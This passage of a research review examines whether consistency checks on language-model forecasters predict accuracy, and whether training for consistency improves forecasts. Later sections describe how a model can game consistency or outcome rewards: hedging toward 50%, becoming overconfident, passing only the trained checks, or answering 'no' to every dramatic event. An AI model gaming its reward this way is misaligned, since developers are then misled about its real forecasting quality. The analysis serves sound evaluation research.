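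These results were all close to random guessing. For chain-of-thought reasoning on forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. At this level of accuracy, almost any confidence makes the Brier score worse. If events happen half the time regardless of the forecast, a forecast that is d away from 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + d². Reasoning that pushes forecasts from 30% and 70% to 20% and 80% would then worsen the expected score from 0.29 to 0.34.

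A positive slope usually means that beliefs move away from 50%, so it would correlate with worse scores among forecasters with very little knowledge. The same movement would improve the score of a better forecaster whose first answers were too close to 50%. The correlation may therefore weaken or reverse for the much more accurate models of 2026.

Taking the absolute value also counts chance deviations from zero as violations. The scores for debate on forecasting questions were mostly negative and never significant, yet their absolute values average 0.027, not far below the mean of 0.037 for chain of thought. Some of the violation in these regressions is therefore probably noise, and some is movement back towards the average belief, the opposite of entrenchment.

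He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a correlation with accuracy for paper acceptance, although a figure caption in the same paper describes the correlation as positive "across all setups". They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as a ground truth. This is plausible, but they have still shown a link with accuracy only for forecasting questions.

They also claim to have shown a causal link between entrenchment and accuracy on forecasting questions. The regressions can't support this, since they control for only a few known differences between the setups. The researchers did choose the prompts, and the prior-conforming prompt both increased entrenchment on forecasting questions and stopped reasoning from bringing beliefs closer to the truth. But that prompt also forbade mentioning opposing arguments, which could have reduced accuracy by itself. Across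 all the experiments, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, despite widespread entrenchment.

### Are better models simply better at both?

More capable models probably have more world knowledge, so their forecasts are more accurate. They probably also make fewer errors in interpreting questions, such as missing a negation, so their forecasts are more consistent. Consistency and accuracy would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they found.

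To find out how large a part, we would also need the correlation between consistency and MMLU error, which they don't report. If it were 0.7, then among forecasters with the same MMLU error, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score on the platform questions would be 0.39 instead of 0.62.

Someone choosing among very different models may not care why consistency correlates with accuracy. If consistent models are usually better forecasters, consistency is a useful guide either way. The cause matters more to a developer comparing two versions of one model, or several models of similar general ability, because much of the correlation may disappear in those comparisons.

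Comparing a model with itself before and after training avoids some of the differences between models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. After training, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, with drops of 75% on the And check and 67% on Consequence, but it became less consistent on Negation. Training a model to forecast can therefore make it more consistent on some checks, which is another way consistency and accuracy could be correlated without consistency causing accuracy.

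Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on questions whose correct probabilities can be calculated. Each model received short sets of records, such as the past reports of several news sources. In separate sessions, it gave the probability that a new claim was true, the probability that a particular source was careful, the probability of the claim if that source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careless. By the law of total probability, the last three answers imply a probability for the claim, which should match the model's direct answer.

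The models whose answers matched better were usually more accurate too. In this table, both columns are average differences in log-odds, the first between the direct and implied probabilities and the second between the direct answer and the truth:

| Model | Inconsistency | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
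| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.85. But Gemini and GLM were equally inconsistent, and Gemini's error was nearly twice GLM's. Claude Haiku was the least consistent of the seven models but still more accurate than Gemini.

In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) found no agreement between the accuracy and consistency rankings of four systems: a commercial decision service called Jev, a small model called Kev, and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They tested the systems on 1,000 small invented populations, each with a calculable answer. Kev was the most accurate, followed by Jev, the post-trained Qwen and the base Qwen. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.09 for Jev, 0.12 for the base Qwen, 0.51 for Kev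 and 0.80 for the post-trained Qwen. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency is zero.

Four systems are too few to establish much, and for the two versions of Qwen, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer labels from the output layer instead of asking for a number. When they swapped the order and labels of "yes" and "no", the gap for the post-trained Qwen fell from 0.80 to 0.44, so much of the gap probably came from the answer format. Still, the experiment shows that the most accurate system in a group can give badly inconsistent probabilities if the inconsistency comes from how it reports them.

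### Finding the wrong forecast

Even if consistency and accuracy were perfectly correlated across models, that would not show which of a model's forecasts are wrong. Suppose one model is both less consistent and less accurate than another, but its contradictions are all about economics and its large errors are all about politics. Comparing the two models would suggest that inconsistent forecasts are less accurate. But discarding the first model's inconsistent forecasts would remove only forecasts about economics, where it is more accurate.

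The correlations reported by Paleka and colleagues and by Andrews and Sarkar all compare different forecasters, so they don't show whether a forecaster makes larger errors on the questions where it contradicts itself. Paleka and colleagues have released their questions, forecasts and scores, which someone could use to check this.

Potash found that larger inconsistencies went with larger errors within every model on his constructed questions, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average error of the direct answer was 0.41 in log-odds when it nearly matched the implied probability, and 1.68 when the two were more than 0.5 apart. If the correct probability is 50%, these errors correspond to answers of about 60% and 84%. The other models showed smaller differences, and GPT-6.1 Sol had only two inconsistencies that large.

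Part of this relationship is unavoidable, as Potash points out. If the direct and implied probabilities are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, but it may be the implied one. Where Gemini was very inconsistent, the implied probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was usually closer. A contradiction therefore shows that at least one answer in a group is wrong, but choosing which to keep requires knowing how that model tends to fail.

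These questions also came with all the information needed to answer them, unlike real forecasts, so a wrong answer was a failure of reasoning. Forecasts are often wrong because the model lacks a fact. A model that doesn't know a minister has resigned will make the same mistake in all its answers about the minister, and those answers can still be perfectly consistent with each other.

Chen and Li measured how much error can remain hidden in this way. In one of their examples, the correct probability is 69.4%. Jev gave 84% when asked about the event directly and 97% when asked to choose between two options. The answers are 13 points apart, so without knowing the correct probability we could infer that their errors add up to at least 13 points. The errors actually add up to about 42 points, because both answers are too high and the gap between them doesn't include the error they share.

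Across such pairs, disagreement accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error. Using disagreement to choose which answers to rely on did not consistently work better than using the system's own confidence.

### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster could be certain of one complete description of the future. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is sure every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Such a forecaster assigns 100% to every statement that is true in that future and 0% to every other statement. It satisfies all ten rules, including those with conditional probabilities, because any probability conditional on an event it considers impossible is multiplied by zero. If every forecast is wrong, its Brier score is 1, four times the score for random guessing.

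Language models can have milder versions of this problem. A model whose training data end early may be consistent but out of date. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model whose training ended earlier can have a worse Brier score than a weaker one. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and others, which found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

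A forecaster can also pass many consistency checks without any information about the outcomes. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. It passes Negation because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and it passes AndOr because both sides of the equation equal 100%. It also passes Paraphrase, Consequence, And, Or and ExpEvidence.

The forecaster fails the other three rules. But requires the chance of "A or B" to equal the chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A", and the forecaster gives all three as 50%. For Cond, the product of 50% and 50% is 25%, but the forecaster gives the joint event 50%. This mismatch allows a guaranteed profit of 0.069, about seven times the threshold for failure. For CondCond, the product is 12.5%.

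Paleka and colleagues don't divide the checks in this way, but their correlations with the Brier score suggest that the division matters. Averaging them within each group gives:

| Checks | Arbitrage, platform | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platform | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that a constant 50% fails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The seven that it passes | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

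One possible reason is that forecasters that stay too close to 50% do well on the seven checks even when they are inaccurate. The other three checks penalize this caution, so they would separate cautious forecasters from accurate ones. This explanation is plausible because Zhu and Griffiths found a similar bias towards 50% in older models.

The pattern has exceptions. A constant forecast of 50% passes the And check, yet that check had arbitrage correlations of 0.68 and 0.54. The same forecast fails the But check, which had an arbitrage correlation of only 0.20 on the platform questions. With so few forecasters and only three checks in one group, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

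Paleka and colleagues recognize that a forecaster could pass several checks by always answering 50%, but argue that passing a wide variety of checks should be difficult without a consistent model of the world. This is a reasonable prediction about current language models, which don't follow such simple strategies, and it supports using many checks together.

However, the ten checks are not varied enough to rule out a forecaster that ignores the world. Suppose it gives every simple event a 50% chance, treats all events as independent, and calculates its answers to combined questions from their wording. It answers 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B", 25% to "B but not A", and 50% to "B given A". These answers pass all ten checks. Its Brier score on the original questions is exactly 0.25, so the rule that excluded forecasters with scores worse than 0.25 would have kept it in the sample, with perfect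 consistency and the worst accuracy the rule allowed.

This strategy works because the wording of the combined questions shows how they are related. It would fail if the relation depended on knowledge of the world. For example, the forecaster would give each of three candidates for the same office a 50% chance if asked about them separately, for a total of 150%. Such questions would therefore better test whether a forecaster has a model of the world, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

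## Does making a forecaster more consistent make it more accurate?

The correlations in the previous section are across different models, so other differences between those models could explain them. A stronger test is to take one forecaster, remove its contradictions, and see whether its accuracy improves. Researchers have done this by correcting a model's answers afterwards and by training models to contradict themselves less.

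### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

The trader in the arbitrage metric leaves behind a consistent set of prices. Paleka and colleagues turned these prices into forecasts with a program they call ArbitrageForecaster, which wraps around an ordinary forecaster. To answer a question, it takes three steps:

1. It generates the related questions for one check, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks the ordinary forecaster each of these questions separately.
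3. It calculates the trader's corrected prices and returns the one for the original question.

ArbitrageForecaster makes the probabilities within each set of questions consistent, but it builds a new set for every question it answers, so its answers to different questions may still conflict. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 to return about 0.55 for the original question, and combines 0.6 and 0.7 to return about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. The two answers still differ by about 0.1, as they did before the correction.

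One remedy is to apply the method to its own output. A second ArbitrageForecaster uses the first as its ordinary forecaster, so it combines 0.55 and 0.65 and returns 0.60 for the original question. If a further paraphrase gets 0.6, the second level returns 0.65 for the first paraphrase, and the gap between the question and its paraphrase shrinks from ten points to five. But unless the program reuses earlier answers, each level doubles the number of forecasts, so four levels take 16 forecasts to answer one question.

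Negation should be easier to fix than Paraphrase. Negating a question twice gives the original question, so the program should use the same two forecasts whichever question it starts with. If it does, its two answers add up to 100% after a single correction.

Paleka and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o-mini with up to four levels. Correcting for Negation or Paraphrase reduced violations of that check, and more levels reduced them further. Correcting for both reduced violations of both. The gain was smallest for ExpEvidence, where the team applied up to four corrections in sequence instead of using recursion. The corrected forecasters did not reliably do better on other checks or forecast more accurately. The team calls these runs preliminary because cost limited them to one model and a few combinations of checks.

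### Where does the guaranteed gain go?

This result is compatible with the guarantee that the corrected prices have a better total logarithmic score whatever happens, because the guarantee covers the whole set of questions and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the corrected forecasts.

Suppose a model rightly gives an event a 10% chance, then overlooks the word "not" in the negated question and answers 10% again. The trader cannot tell which answer is wrong, so it moves both to 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error on the negated question falls from 0.81 to 0.25, which lowers the total from 0.82 to 0.50. But the squared error on the original question, the only one anyone wanted a forecast for, rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

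The correction therefore improves the forecast for the original question only if the forecasts for the generated questions contain useful information about the original. If the model forecasts the generated questions badly, most of the guaranteed improvement is in those forecasts.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which has its own version of the guarantee. Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, measured by the sum of squared changes, reduces the total squared error in every possible outcome. This correction, called *projection*, still doesn't identify which forecast was wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%. If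 the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and projection makes it less accurate.

### Reading the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan, Alur and their colleagues thought the reasoning behind the forecasts might show which one to trust. One forecast in the example might rest on recent polls and the other on general remarks about the economy. So they trained a second model to read the reasoning and revise the forecasts.

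Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with a search engine, and the questions came from ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related ones:

- the opposite of the original question;
- where possible, two or more alternatives that, together with the original event, cover every possibility exactly once;
- a chain of events in which each implies the next, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%.

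A language model checked the clusters, which averaged about seven questions each, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 150 clusters they reviewed by hand. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its answer.

The second model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It received every question in the cluster with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning, and answered "yes" or "no" to one question at a time. The researchers took the revised forecast from the probabilities it assigned to those two words. This procedure doesn't force the revised forecasts to be consistent, so the model had to learn consistency.

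Training minimized a sum of three terms:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency.

The first term uses only the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The second discourages changes without a good reason. The third penalizes contradictions within a cluster. For example, if the forecasts for an event and its opposite are a and b, the penalty is (a + b − 1)². In a chain, where each event implies the next, the penalty is the average amount by which an event's forecast exceeds the next event's forecast.

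The training questions came from March 2025 to February 2026, and the test used 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the type of inconsistency.

The table compares this method with several others, and negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers forecasts that should add up to 100%, and "chains" covers sequences of forecasts that should rise or stay level.

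| Method | Brier score | Sums | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the forecasts without seeing the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 replaces the trained model and sees the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
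| Full method without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method with ten runs of one question instead of a cluster | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Two of these methods removed every contradiction without using any outcomes. Projection slightly improved accuracy, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts reduced it. Evidently, perfectly consistent forecasts can still differ a lot in accuracy.

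The published figures also show how a guaranteed gain can go to the wrong questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites, although both concern the same events. The simplest correction for such a pair is to average the forecast for the event with 100% minus the forecast for its opposite. The squared error of an average of two forecasts is the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. The average squared gap was 0.047, so this correction would have given a Brier score of

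(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524.

This is much better than 0.1765 for the opposites, but slightly worse than 0.1517 for the original questions. The pairs would have become perfectly consistent, but the benchmark forecasts would not have improved. Projection did better because it also used the alternatives and the chains.

### How much of the gain comes from consistency?

The full method combines training on outcomes, reading the reasoning, and a penalty for inconsistency. Without the penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7% instead of 9.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The penalty made the forecasts much more consistent but not detectably more accurate.

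The related questions did not detectably improve accuracy either. When the model was given ten separate runs of GPT-5.1 on the same question instead of a cluster of related questions, its Brier score was almost as good, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.78). But most of the improvement disappeared when the model was not given the reasoning. The accuracy gain seems to come mainly from training a model on past outcomes to weigh several lines of reasoning.

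Even that gain may be smaller than it looks. Averaging ten forecasts gave a 6.6% improvement, which was not statistically significantly different from the full method's (p = 0.21). GPT-5.1 also used a search engine whose date filters can let through later information. If some of its reasoning contained traces of the outcome, a model trained on outcomes might have learned to detect them.

Yuan, Alur and their colleagues conclude that each of their three ingredients is necessary to improve both accuracy and consistency. This is fair if the goal is to improve both at once, since no other method in the table matched the full method on both. But it doesn't mean that each ingredient improves accuracy. For someone who needs forecasts that don't contradict each other, the valuable result is that removing most of the contradictions didn't detectably reduce accuracy.

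The test did not fully isolate the effect of the consistency penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, they gave its weight to the Brier score, which then counted for 0.66 instead of 0.33. The comparison therefore shows that accuracy was about the same whether that third of the training objective rewarded consistency or accuracy on known outcomes. A clearer test would remove the penalty and keep the other two weights fixed. Training a model on the penalty without any outcomes would also be useful, because questions about the distant future have no outcomes to train on yet.

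### Training on outcomes alone

Training a forecaster for accuracy can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions about events up to April 2025, which language models had written from news articles. The model had to name an answer to each question and give the probability that it was correct. For example, a later question produced by the same process was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date in July 2025.

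The training method, reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that earn more than the average reward more likely. The training did not use yes-or-no questions because a model with bad reasoning still gets half of them right by guessing, and training would then reinforce the bad reasoning.

The reward has two parts. One is simply for a correct answer. The other depends on the stated probability q, and equals 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, this part rewards honesty. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right and it reports p, the expected reward is

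p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the second part of the reward averages only 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing from looking for a good guess. This probably explains why Chandak and colleagues found that using the second part alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess by 0.05. Rewarding only correct answers, however, made the stated probabilities less reliable.

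Neither part rewards consistency, but on questions about 2025 to 2028, the trained model contradicted itself less on most checks. The project's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, gives these changes in the average violation:

| Check | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% |
| AndOr | −25% | −9% |
| And | −75% | −42% |
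| But | −31% | −14% |
| ExpEvidence | −18% | −19% |
| Overall | −15% | −4% |

The overall improvement was small, especially on the frequentist metric. The list also leaves out Cond and CondCond, the checks that tracked accuracy best in the tests of Paleka and colleagues. It is unclear why Negation got worse. Training on questions where most guesses are wrong might have taught the model to give lower probabilities overall. Forecasts of 45% for an event and 50% for its negation might then fall to 35% and 40%, lowering their sum from 95% to 75%. The And and Consequence checks are inequalities, so they leave more room for such a shift.

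An improving forecaster can therefore get worse on a particular check. A developer who had watched only the Negation check would have concluded that the training was failing.

### Consistency as a reward

A developer can calculate a consistency reward immediately, even for questions about 2040, but can calculate an accuracy reward only once the outcome is known. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) discuss another reason for extra rewards in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. A forecasting model can often earn a reward without sound reasoning, for example by answering "no" to every question about a dramatic event. They call this the simple reward structure problem and propose additional rewards and subquestions to address it. Andrews describes these additional rewards as consistency-based.

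Lee and colleagues also point to the bot that won one of Metaculus's quarterly bot tournaments. It considered related possibilities alongside the original question. If asked whether economic growth would first turn negative in the autumn, it also considered the summer and the winter. The method may have helped the bot win, but the tournament result doesn't show how the bot would have done without it.

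Andrews proposes using the profit per unit stake as a training penalty, calculated on generated events with known logical relations, but doesn't report any training experiments. He suggests describing the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty also applies when the model's answer changes with the wording. He intends the penalty to supplement other training signals, because a model with no contradictions could still make terrible forecasts.

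*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reports such experiments and also gives a reason to expect contradictions in models that learn by predicting text. Suppose two authors write equally often, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. The first writes 70% of the formal texts and the second writes 70% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of these texts would give the claim 70% when the question is formal and 30% when it is casual. A trader could buy at 0.30, sell at 0.70, and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More text from the same authors would not help, because the predictor is already perfect at its task. The contradiction appears only when the person asking chooses the style, because the style is then not evidence about the claim.

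Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, such as which of two mountains is higher, and added a penalty equal to a trader's profit. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. These questions had known answers, so the results don't directly measure the penalty's effect on forecasting.

In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations. But accuracy on new facts was 79%, compared with 86% for models trained without the penalty. On questions that required a chain of comparisons, models with the penalty averaged 70% and models without it averaged 95%. Two of the four models with the penalty did no better than chance on these questions. Some of the models that failed had moved all their probabilities to 50%, while others had become nearly certain of answers that were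 consistent with each other but largely unrelated to the truth.

This happened even though there is always a consistent set of forecasts with a better total score. The penalty is zero for every consistent set, so it does not steer the model toward the accurate ones. The model's other training has to do that, and in two of the four runs the training on facts was not enough.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on those statements in the consistency checks whose truth was known. He calls this an anchor. The table compares ten models trained on facts alone with ten that also had the penalty and the anchor:

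| | Facts alone | With penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The contradictions mostly disappeared, but accuracy changed by less than the variation between runs. As with the forecasts from GPT-5.1, the gain in consistency brought no clear gain in accuracy. Another change may have helped prevent collapse. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored the model on accuracy as well as consistency and kept the best version, which would have excluded versions that had collapsed.

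A further experiment removed the penalty and kept the anchor to known answers. The profit on negations fell by more than half, to 0.118. The profit across formats did not fall, which suggests that anchoring a model to known answers is not enough to stop its forecasts from depending on how a question is asked.

### Satisfying the reward without forecasting better

A model can reduce a consistency penalty by moving its forecasts only part of the way toward the constant 50% described in the previous section. Suppose it gives 90% to an event and 20% to its negation, which add up to 110%. Moving both forecasts halfway to 50% gives 70% and 35%, which add up to 105%. This halves the excess over 100%, but it adds no new information about the event and makes the forecasts less informative.

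A penalty based on the arbitrage metric strengthens the incentive to make less confident forecasts. When the probabilities for a statement and its negation miss summing to 1 by ten points, the penalty is more than five times as large at 0.89 and 0.01 as at 0.5 and 0.6. A model that can't close this gap can still remove four fifths of the penalty by moving its forecasts closer to 0.5.

A model can also avoid large contradictions by being extremely confident. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself very little on most of Dragonevskiy's checks, but it was also nearly certain of almost all its answers. He concludes that some of the apparent improvement from smaller to larger models was unjustified confidence, which could not be distinguished from real knowledge by the size of the contradictions.

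A model can also learn to pass only the particular checks used in its training. Tests of ArbitrageForecaster showed that removing violations of one check does not necessarily reduce violations of another. Paleka and colleagues warn that consistency could be "Goodharted", meaning that a model learns to raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure. They also suggest training a model on the output of its own ArbitrageForecaster, but this could teach it the wrong corrections. In the earlier example, the model that overlooked the word "not" would learn to replace a good forecast of 10% with 50%.

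As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose an adversary, a second system that chooses the checks it predicts the model will fail. If the model learned to handle negations, the adversary would move on to joint events or unusual wordings. Andrews similarly suggests having a second model propose new problems based on which earlier ones produced the largest penalties. Paleka and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option, which is to pick a few checks at random for each question.

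Dragonevskiy tested a simple adversary, a small neural network that received eight possible bets at a time, four on related statements and four decoys on unrelated ones. Its inputs included the model's probabilities and some features of the wording, but not which bets were decoys. It learned to place 75% of its money on the real bets, up from about 50%, and training against it removed contradictions about as well as training against a trader given the right bets. But accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 74%, compared with 91% in the anchored experiment above. The adversary also chose from a prepared list, which is much easier than inventing good forecasting questions.

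An adversary can make it harder for a model to pass a consistency test by memorizing templates or working out answers from the wording. If the adversary knows that three candidates are running for the same office, it can catch a model that gives each of them a 50% chance of winning. But if the model's forecasts are all consistent, the adversary has no bet that is guaranteed to make money, however inaccurate the forecasts are. It could force the model to make the three chances add up to 100%, but 90%, 5% and 5% would pass just as well as 5%, 5% and 90%.
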